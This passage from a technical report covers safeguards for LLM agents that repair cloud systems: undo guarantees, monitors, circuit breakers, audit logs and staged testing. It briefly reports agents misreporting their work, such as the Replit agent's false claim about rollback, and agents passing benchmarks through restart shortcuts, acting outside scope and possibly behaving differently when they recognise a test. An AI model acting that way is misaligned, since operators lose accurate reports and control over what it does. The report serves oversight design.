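Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee Transactional No-Regression. It means that whenever no repair is in progress, severity is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. The guarantee depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and each transaction has a limited length.

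The proof goes one transaction at a time. Suppose severity starts at 15. Reading logs doesn't change it. A repair that STRATUS keeps ends at 15 or lower, and one that it undoes returns the system to its starting state. The next transaction therefore also starts at 15 or lower, and the same argument applies. The limit on transaction length keeps the system from spending too long in the middle of a repair, but the proof doesn't need it.

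The guarantee does not cover what happens during a repair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent stops all copies of a service, installs a faulty program image and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before undo returns it to 15. The record between transactions shows 15 throughout, although users experienced a severity of 30 during the repair.

Aborting when severity first rises would not solve this, because good repairs can also make things worse for a while. In another example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during a successful upgrade and ends at 11. Halfway through, this upgrade looks almost the same as the faulty one. An operator could still set a ceiling on severity and a time limit. STRATUS limits the number of commands, but one command can run for minutes.

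The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it. A real memory leak keeps growing while the agent reads logs, so severity can rise above its starting level even if STRATUS changes nothing. The guarantee therefore limits only the lasting harm from the agent's own actions.

### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

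| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 73 seconds |

Retrying from the state left by a failed repair solved only one more problem than a single attempt. The researchers attribute this to failed repairs damaging the system further, which makes the next attempt harder. With so few problems, the difference between nine and three is barely large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

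On ITBench, another benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo, and about 2 of 18 with a single attempt. In most of the solved cases, a restart happened to remove the simulated fault, so the agent seldom needed to reverse anything. Success on ITBench also depends mainly on whether alerts clear, so a bad setting left behind by a failed attempt would go undetected.

These scores are dated, since GPT-4o is from 2024. A newer model that more often chose the right repair on the first try would gain less from retries, but it would still need a way to undo failed repairs.

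### Why a restart cannot be undone

STRATUS records each change on a stack and undoes the most recent one first. This suits Kubernetes because its controllers work from a declared state, so STRATUS can undo a change to a setting by restoring the old declaration.

A restart does not change the declaration. Chen and colleagues' example stack includes deleting a pod, the Kubernetes unit that holds one running copy of a service. Restoring the recorded settings cannot recover what that copy held in memory.

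Other designs classify restarts differently:

| Design | Label for a restart | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler's gate | Restartable | The gate can run it again if it fails |
| STRATUS | Undoable | The undo agent restores the recorded settings |
| GuardedAct | 0.10 out of 1 for reversibility | A human is more likely to review it first |

The labels describe different properties of an action. Bindschaedler asks whether repeating the action is safe, Chen and colleagues ask whether a command exists that restores the settings, and Cai and colleagues ask how easily operators can remove the effects. Only the last comes close to what an operator needs to know before restarting a cache, but a single score for all restarts cannot distinguish a program with nothing in memory from one that is useful only for the data it keeps there.

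Dai and colleagues score components separately, but they rate clearing a cache as far easier to reverse than restarting a database. Their model learns from logs of whether past rollbacks succeeded within a time limit. If the logs record a cache as restored once its program is running, even if the cache is still empty, the model will learn to ignore the lost contents.

In the shop, this would break STRATUS's guarantee. With all weights set to 1, a slow checkout might have a severity of 2, for one alert and one broken agreement. After the agent restarts the session cache, four components could have alerts and three could have broken agreements, raising the severity to 7. STRATUS would try to undo the restart by restoring settings that had never changed. The cache would still be empty, and severity would stay at 7 until someone reduced the load on the database.

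### When undo destroys newer work

Restoring the exact state from before an agent's action can cause harm if someone else has made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file after someone else had changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the other person's work every time, while merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a human to resolve.

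The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state, so the undo looked perfect, but it also destroyed the user's row. A safer method resets a value only if it is still the one the agent wrote. In the tests, this method undid the agent's change when someone had changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the same row.

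The tests used a few invented files and databases, and no two writers acted at the same moment. They show that these losses can happen but don't measure how often. They also show why STRATUS needs its first two assumptions to hold together, because restoring a checkpoint exactly is safe only if nobody else has written anything since. An operator can lock a service's settings during a repair, but a shop's order database takes new orders all the time. For this reason, GitHub's engineers could not simply reverse their failover.

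An exact undo, according to Waghmare and Sufi, requires a complete record of the earlier state, authority to restore it without another person's help, and certainty that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A restart that causes requests to fail could not be undone exactly. Their scheme lists changes to availability as "hard to recover".

### Compensation, backups and actions with no undo

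When an agent can't restore the old state, it may be able to compensate, which means taking a new action that offsets the first. If a repair causes a payment system to charge a card twice, a refund returns the money, but the customer will still have been without it for a while.

Bindschaedler's gate keeps a journal of each repair's start, completed steps and outcome. If the gate crashes during a repair, it reads the journal after restarting and either finishes the repair or reverses it. If a compensating action fails, the gate alerts an operator instead of trying to compensate for that failure.

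Restoring the agent from a saved copy can introduce new errors. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that change course during a task, points out that an agent's own state and the changes it has made to the world need different kinds of rollback. After a restore, the shop's agent might have no memory of having already restarted payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that a restored agent may repeat a request in slightly different words, so that other systems treat it as new and, for example, send a second payment. Recording such effects outside the agent and reusing the recorded result prevents this. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

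Backups can make a deletion reversible. STRATUS moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The copy must exist before the action starts, and Waghmare and Sufi advise treating the action as unprotected if the system cannot confirm the copy. The copy must also survive the action, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost along with its database. Restoring four terabytes at 200 megabytes per second takes more than five and a half hours and does not recover writes made since the backup.

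Some actions, such as revealing a password or deleting the only copy of a record, cannot be undone or usefully compensated for. For these, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach.

Even a planned rollback can fail. Cai and colleagues found that rollback succeeded in 55% of the cases that needed it when the model acted directly, and in 90% with GuardedAct. They credit the simulation, which checks in advance that rollback is possible. The gate also sends many hard-to-reverse actions to humans, which may explain part of the gain. If 10% of repairs fail their health check and 10% of rollbacks fail, one repair in 100 leaves the system neither repaired nor restored to its earlier state.

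### Watching the agent itself

A monitor also needs to watch for patterns across actions that each look reasonable. The simplest pattern is repetition. Counting identical commands misses an agent that rewords a command or alternates between two actions, so the monitor should compare each action's type, target and resulting state. If an autoscaler keeps replacing the copies that the agent removes, the system keeps returning to an earlier state and another removal is unlikely to help.

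A strict limit on retries would also stop useful work. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times in more than 30%. It allows nine retries, so one incident can involve ten repairs of 20 commands each, or 200 commands. That many attempts make sense only if the agent can undo each one before trying the next. For repairs that cannot be undone, such as restarts, a limit of one or two is safer.

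A long run is a warning sign. STRATUS averaged 126 steps per problem with the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, compared with 46 with GPT-4o, and solved a third as many problems.

Scope drift is harder to notice. If the shop's agent empties the session cache and then restarts the overloaded database, it has moved from fixing a slow checkout to acting on a component that was healthy when the incident began. The monitor should keep the original list of affected services and require human approval before the agent acts on anything outside it, especially if the agent's own action caused the new symptom.

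An action budget can limit the total harm an agent does. If the shop handles a million checkout requests a month and its SLO allows 1% to miss the target, 10,000 may fail or be slow. An operator might let the agent use 5% of that allowance, or 500 requests, on one incident. At the failure rates Candea and colleagues measured on their auction site, 500 requests would be enough for six microreboots but not a full restart.

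*AIR* checks for harm after each tool call the agent makes. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, the condition to check and the response. When a check finds harm, the agent contains it, restores a safe state and abandons its original task. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans. *AIR* detected more than 90% of incidents in tests with coding, robotic and computer-use agents. An IT operator could use the same rule format but have a separate monitor do the checking. In the shop, a rule triggered by any restart could check whether the session database is receiving more than 1,500 reads per second and, if so, respond by limiting traffic and calling an engineer.

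### Circuit breakers and the emergency stop

A circuit breaker responds to these signs by blocking further actions until a human resets it or a set time has passed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google requires automatic circuit breakers and rate limits for its agents, and that people must be able to interrupt any action. Reasonable triggers for the shop would be two failed health checks in a row, one failed undo, or a return to an earlier state. The breaker should cover all agents that can touch the same service, or a second agent may continue where the first one stopped.

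Google's engineers also have an emergency stop called the "Red Button". It can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval (L3) across all of Google's systems. The last option still lets agents investigate and propose repairs, which engineers may want during a large outage.

Stopping an action halfway can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose an engineer stops an upgrade after the agent has shut down all copies of the payments service but before it starts the new ones. The service stays down because Kubernetes maintains the declared number of copies, which is now zero. Each type of action therefore needs a rule for whether to finish, reverse or hold it when someone interrupts.

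*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as the most demanding way to interrupt an agent, because the surrounding system must save the agent's state and provide a compensating action for every change. The proposed design can also trigger a rollback when a deferred action times out, so that the action does not wait indefinitely for an answer.

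### The audit record

An engineer who takes over from an agent needs to know exactly what it did. Google keeps an unalterable record of each agent's actions. A useful entry includes the alert, the evidence, the state before the action, the exact command, the gate's decision, any human approval and the health checks that followed.

The gate and the monitor should write this record, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. The Replit agent, for example, wrongly said a rollback would not work. The record should include the agent's explanation but label it as the agent's, because protecting an entry from changes does not make it true. The record can be used to restore deleted data only if it contains that data.

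### When the monitor fails too

A monitor that runs on the same machines as the services it watches can fail with them, and the lack of alerts then looks the same as normal operation. During AWS's October 2025 outage, the system that checked the load balancers became overloaded and its results arrived late. The agent that restarted its own gateway lost its connection to its owner when the gateway failed, so it could not report the problem.

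One safeguard is to make the agent's write access expire unless the monitor renews it. The monitor could renew it every 30 seconds, but only while it receives fresh measurements. If the monitor stops, the agent can still read but can't change anything once its access expires. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about three more actions before then, so the renewal period should be short. A fault in the monitor would also stop the agent from making changes, perhaps during an outage in which it would have been useful, so an engineer must be ready to take over.

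The engineer also needs to know if the monitor stops. A small second monitor, run by another provider, can check for a regular signal from the first and phone the engineer if it doesn't arrive. The second monitor can also make test purchases from outside the shop's network, which would reveal an outage even if every internal dashboard looked normal. The first monitor should also check the second.

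The emergency stop and the tools for undoing changes need the same separation. If the stop button requires a login from the shop's accounts service, nobody can press it when that service is down. The shop could keep an emergency login elsewhere and practise using it with the monitor switched off, to check that the agent loses its write access.

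## Testing an agent before giving it more authority

Gates, reviewers and monitors limit the harm from a bad repair, but an operator still has to decide which repairs an agent may make alone. The best basis for that decision is tests of the same kind of repair under similar conditions. An agent that can find the causes of failures in old logs may be unable to repair a live service.

### Stages of testing

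Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent start with recorded data and gradually gain the power to make changes. They also grade evidence from E0 (an untested design) to E4 (a controlled comparison in production). The table applies their grades to five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Grade | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent investigates recorded incidents | E2 | Whether it finds known causes and proposes the engineers' repair | What a different repair would have done |
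| Fault injection | The agent repairs deliberate faults on a test cluster | E1 | Whether its actions work and what else they disturb | How it handles natural faults |
| Shadow operation | The agent investigates live alerts, and software logs its proposals without running them | E3 | Whether it copes with current data and false alerts | What its repairs would do |
| Approved actions | The agent carries out repairs that an engineer has accepted | E3 | What those repairs do in production | What the rejected repairs would have done |
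| Autonomy for one action type | The agent acts alone on some services, and a comparison group keeps the old procedure | E4 | Whether outcomes improve | Every other action type |

Fault injection has a lower grade than replay because its failures are artificial, but it is the first stage at which the agent can act. A company needs both. In a replay of the shop's payments leak, the agent might propose restarting the session cache. The replay would show that the engineers chose a different repair, but not how the extra reads caused by a restart would affect the database. Replays also make diagnosis too easy if they include data that engineers collected only after they suspected the cause. The test should give the agent only the data available at the time of the alert.

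In shadow operation, engineers should diagnose the incident before they see the agent's proposal, or their agreement with it will tell the company little. A clean record of approved actions is also limited evidence, because it partly reflects the work of reviewers who rejected some of the bad repairs. To estimate how the agent would behave alone, the company should count each rejected proposal as an error unless a later check shows that it was sound.

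A grade applies only to the component tested. If a company has used an agent's data collector in production for a year but has tested the agent's diagnoses only on old incidents, the evidence for the diagnoses is still E2.

### What repair benchmarks count

Public repair benchmarks belong to the fault-injection stage and differ in what they accept as a repair. AIOpsLab passes an agent if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert clears. SREGym, a 2026 successor, requires that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. According to a comparison in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), none of the three checks for damage elsewhere or retests the repair later.

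Fu and colleagues' own benchmark has 20 tasks on three applications, one of them a chat service spread over 47 pods. The agent has an hour, after which software sends fresh traffic for three minutes and measures errors, delays and completed requests. The software also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds, and it fails any agent that went beyond its permitted scope or damaged protected data. They ran 3,000 trials with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Agents failed because of wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that caused new damage.

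Other 2026 tests that Fu and colleagues cite also show a large gap between diagnosis and safe repair. In R2Act, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. In DBA-Bench, human database administrators repaired 93.4% of the scenarios safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

An average pass rate can also fail to show how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task. *InfraBench* (2026) gives each agent three attempts at every task, each in a fresh environment, and reports single-attempt and best-of-several results separately. An agent with an independent 64.3% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 95% of the time, but in all three only 27% of the time. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for an outage, because a failed first repair may already have done harm. *InfraBench*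 also grades the damage an agent causes. An agent that cuts off its own network connection cannot retry without penalty, and an agent gets zero if it breaks the environment so badly that the checks cannot run.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on continuous work. It injected about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and started the agent every two minutes with a growing list of alerts. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit for grouping an alert into the right incident, another third for also naming the faulty service and the exact cause, and the last third for repairing the fault before it ends by itself. Attempting a forbidden action halves the total score.

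The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, and the one that reached 2.4% was a fixed script without a language model. The score also gives credit for grouping and locating faults, so an agent that grouped and located every fault but repaired none would score 67.

The test was deliberately hard. Faults lasted only four to twelve minutes, about six were active at a time, and the two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were chosen partly for their low price. In easier runs with five faults that lasted until the end, one of the agents repaired half of them. Those runs also differed in other ways, so the lighter load may not explain the whole improvement.

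Tian and colleagues measured harm by counting actions outside the group of services that the incident could affect, and by comparing the number of failed or slow requests with a run in which no agent acted. An agent can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. With Kimi K2.5, a method that wrote one repair plan each time it started took only 1.5% of its actions out of scope, yet users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than with no agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method left users slightly better off than with no agent.

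Each comparison uses a single no-action recording, so chance may explain part of the difference. A company should include several no-action runs in its own tests. Without them, it may blame the agent for a fault that got worse on its own, or credit it with fixing one that would have cleared anyway.

| Benchmark | Measures damage elsewhere | Checks that the repair lasts | Reported repair result |
|---|---|---|---|
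| AIOpsLab | No | No | 69.2% (STRATUS with GPT-4o) |
| ITBench | No | No | 50.0% (STRATUS with GPT-4o) |
| SREGym | No | No | Up to 78.5% |
| DBA-Bench | Yes | No | 17.9% |
| Incident-Arena | Yes | Yes | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | Yes | Until the injected fault ends | 2.4% |

The benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the table does not rank them by difficulty. But two of the three highest figures come from benchmarks where a repair could break a neighbouring service and still get full marks, provided the damage did not trigger the benchmark's checks.

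### Faults that disappear after a restart

The ITBench result shows how a benchmark score can reflect the wrong skill. Chen and colleagues examined how STRATUS had solved 9 of the 18 problems. In eight of the nine, it restarted the failing pods one by one. The software that injected the faults could not recognise a restarted pod, so the fault did not return, the alert cleared and the benchmark recorded a success. If all eight faults had survived a restart and STRATUS had found no other repair, it would have solved 1 of the 18 problems, or about 6%.

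Chen and colleagues warn that this strategy may not work on persistent faults, such as a wrong setting or defective hardware. Such faults are common. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of severe incidents. Restarting a program normally reloads the same code and settings, so these bugs remain.

A company can prevent the shortcut by putting test faults in the stored settings or the program itself, where they survive a restart, and by repeating its checks after another restart. It should also confirm that every test fails when no agent is run and passes when a known correct repair is applied. Fu and colleagues require both results before they accept a task.

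Some tests should contain a false alert and no fault, so that the right action is to change nothing. Fu and colleagues compared benchmarks, and of those that let agents make repairs, only AIOpsLab includes such cases, and only for some of its tasks. An agent that restarted something after every alert could therefore still score well on most of these repair benchmarks.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent that recognises a test might act more carefully there than in production. Realistic names, traffic and alerts make the agent less likely to recognise the test.

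### How many harmless trials are enough

Bindschaedler's 30 harmless incidents on a test cluster are compatible with a harm rate of up to 12%, because an agent with that rate would still get through 30 trials without harm about 2% of the time. If the true harm rate is h and the trials are independent, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the same rule that applies to successful test requests:

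n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − h) ≈ 3 ÷ h

Supporting a harm rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without harm, and supporting one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These counts use a one-sided 95% limit. The 12% figure for 30 trials is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, a stricter standard that would require 368 harmless trials to support a rate below 1%. If one trial is harmful, the one-sided requirement for that rate rises from about 300 trials to about 475.

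Microsoft suggests two to four weeks in Review mode, which may produce far fewer than 300 trials. At two proposals a day, four weeks gives 56, and even if all of them were harmless, the true rate of harmful proposals could be about 5%. A shop with two restarts a week would need almost three years to reach 300 in production. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the first autonomous action be frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. An action the agent performs ten times a day can reach 300 trials in a month.

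The formula also assumes that the trials differ enough to be independent. Restarting the same idle service 300 times mostly repeats one experiment. Changing the schedule of faults moved one agent's SRE-Marathon score from 7.3 to 20.1, even with the same application and model. A company with 20 test scenarios should therefore not treat 15 runs of each as 300 separate incidents.

### Rare incidents with large consequences

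An agent can have a low harm rate and still cause a large expected loss. Suppose 1 incident in 200 occurs when the session database is close to its limit, and a wrong repair then costs 5 million. In all other incidents, a wrong repair costs 20,000. If the agent does harm in half of the dangerous incidents and 0.5% of the others, its overall harm rate is 0.75%, which would satisfy a 1% limit. But its average loss is about 12,600 per incident, and more than 99% of that comes from the dangerous incidents.

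Random sampling is a poor way to find these cases. A sample of 300 incidents would contain one or two on average, and there is a 22% chance it would contain none. The company therefore has to create these cases on the test cluster and report their results separately, because a few failures would be hard to notice among hundreds of routine successes.

For the shop, these tests should include an empty cache at peak traffic, a database copy taken offline for maintenance, two faults at once, and a monitor that stops sending measurements. The test cluster needs production-level load, or it may not reproduce lasting overloads. In some tests, the cause should be missing from the agent's dependency graph. Zhao and colleagues would count a well-supported request for human help as a correct result in such a case. Scoring every request for help as a failure favours agents that guess.

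### Narya, the survey's one production comparison

The only E4 evidence that Zhao and colleagues found comes from Narya, a Microsoft system presented at the OSDI computing conference in 2020. Narya, which does not use a language model, predicts which host machines in Microsoft's cloud are about to fail, then chooses from a fixed set of preventive actions, such as moving customers' virtual machines elsewhere. It runs experiments in production to compare the actions and adjusts its choices based on the results.

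Microsoft reported that over 15 months Narya reduced interruptions to virtual machines by an average of 26% compared with its earlier fixed strategy. This evidence, which covers nine production experiments, is much stronger than a benchmark score because it measures what customers experienced. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to the narrow set of actions and safety conditions. Microsoft could also count interruptions automatically and had enough machines to make comparisons.

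The result supports Microsoft's method of testing Narya more than it supports autonomous agents in general, because a language-model agent that chooses among many repairs for unfamiliar faults has a harder task than Narya did.

A small company could copy the method by randomly assigning suitable incidents to the agent or to its existing procedure, but it might never have enough incidents to detect an improvement. If 10% of ordinary repairs failed and the agent reduced that by 26%, to 7.4%, the company would need roughly 1,800 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with 200 incidents a year would take 18 years to fill both groups. It could still look for large harms, and its vendor could combine results from many customers.

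### Google's test data and nightly evaluations

Google has enough incidents to test its agents continuously. Its software reconstructs what engineers did in past incidents from their chat messages, notes and typed commands. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of test data. Software labels the Bronze data by simple rules. It also labels the Silver data, and Google calibrates those labels against the Gold data, which human experts have verified. Google samples different kinds of incident for manual review to keep the Gold data varied.

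Errors in the labels distort an agent's measured performance. If an agent chooses the right repair 95% of the time but 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured score is only about 86%, assuming its wrong answers never match the wrong labels. Any matches would raise the score and could make a bad agent look good.

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and a fixed program checks the final repair. The repair must match the verified one exactly, including the program and version, so a vague suggestion to "roll back" fails. In one published example, AI Operator misdiagnosed the incident, and the grading model wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

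These replay tests can quickly reveal that an update has made an agent worse, but they compare the agent's repair with the one engineers used, which may not have been the best. An agent is marked wrong for choosing a different repair that would also have worked, and it could be marked right for choosing the same harmful repair as the engineers.

To collect Gold data, software suggests a record of the repair when an engineer reports that an incident is under control. The engineer then accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves time but creates another weakness, because an engineer who accepts a wrong suggestion without checking it adds an error to the data that Google uses to judge its agents.

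Google lets agents move from approved actions (L2) to autonomous ones (L3) only in specific scenarios, after sustained and statistically significant success on Gold data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the required success rate or the number of harmful actions. If AI Operator had acted alone in 3,000 incidents without causing harm, Google would have evidence that the harm rate is below 0.1% for that mix of incidents.

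### When to extend authority and when to withdraw it

Each extension of authority should cover one action on one kind of service under stated conditions. The shop might let its agent add copies of the catalogue service one at a time, up to a fixed maximum, when no release is in progress. Three hundred harmless additions would not show whether the agent can safely restart the payments service.

The harm rate a company can accept depends on the cost of asking a human. In the earlier example, a 10-minute wait for approval cost 10,000. Even if the reviewer caught every mistake, letting the agent act alone would be cheaper when the harm rate multiplied by the cost of a wrong repair was below 10,000. If a wrong repair costs 200,000, the harm rate must be below 5%, which takes about 60 trials without harm to support. If it costs 5 million, the rate must be below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500. Few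 companies will collect 1,500 realistic trials of a database failover, so the failover decision should stay with a human.

Before an agent gains authority, Zhao and colleagues say a reviewer should establish what data supports its claims, which of its tools can change the system, how it expresses uncertainty, and what confirms recovery or triggers a rollback. The reviewer should also check that the agent has passed the test stage required for the new authority.

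They treat authority as something an operator can reverse, not a permanent property of a model. The operator should set the conditions for withdrawal in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running. The shop could use these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Action outside the agent's scope, or harm beyond the predicted blast radius | Require approval for all its actions until engineers find the reason |
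| Three rollbacks in 20 actions when the normal rate is 2% | Require approval for that type of action |
| New model, instructions, tools or permissions | Repeat the replay and test-cluster trials, then return to shadow operation |
| New dependency or loss of measurements | Return the affected services to shadow operation until new tests pass |
| Engineers reject or correct more proposals than before | Review recent proposals and repeat the replay |

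At a normal rollback rate of 2%, three or more rollbacks in a given set of 20 actions would happen by chance only about 0.7% of the time. Checking every new run of 20 would produce more false alarms, but a false alarm only delays repairs while engineers approve them by hand.

A new model needs fresh tests even if it scores higher on public benchmarks, because it may make different mistakes. The old model's harmless trials do not count towards the new one's 300. The operator should therefore pin the model version where the vendor allows it, and keep the old version available while the new one runs in shadow operation. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent's tools can also change while the model's name stays the same, so each test record should include the agent's permissions and the versions of its model, instructions and tools.

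Some agents change without an update from the vendor. The agent described in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) writes repair instructions and fault-detection programs after each incident it resolves. Across 11 test applications, this memory cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%. A separate part of the system writes the general health checks, so the part that makes repairs cannot declare success by changing them. But after a month of incidents, the agent follows instructions that were not part of its original test, and a bad instruction could affect every similar incident later. The system stores the instructions and programs as files with a version history, so a company could hold each change back until it has passed the replay and test-cluster trials, just as it would test a new release of the payments service.
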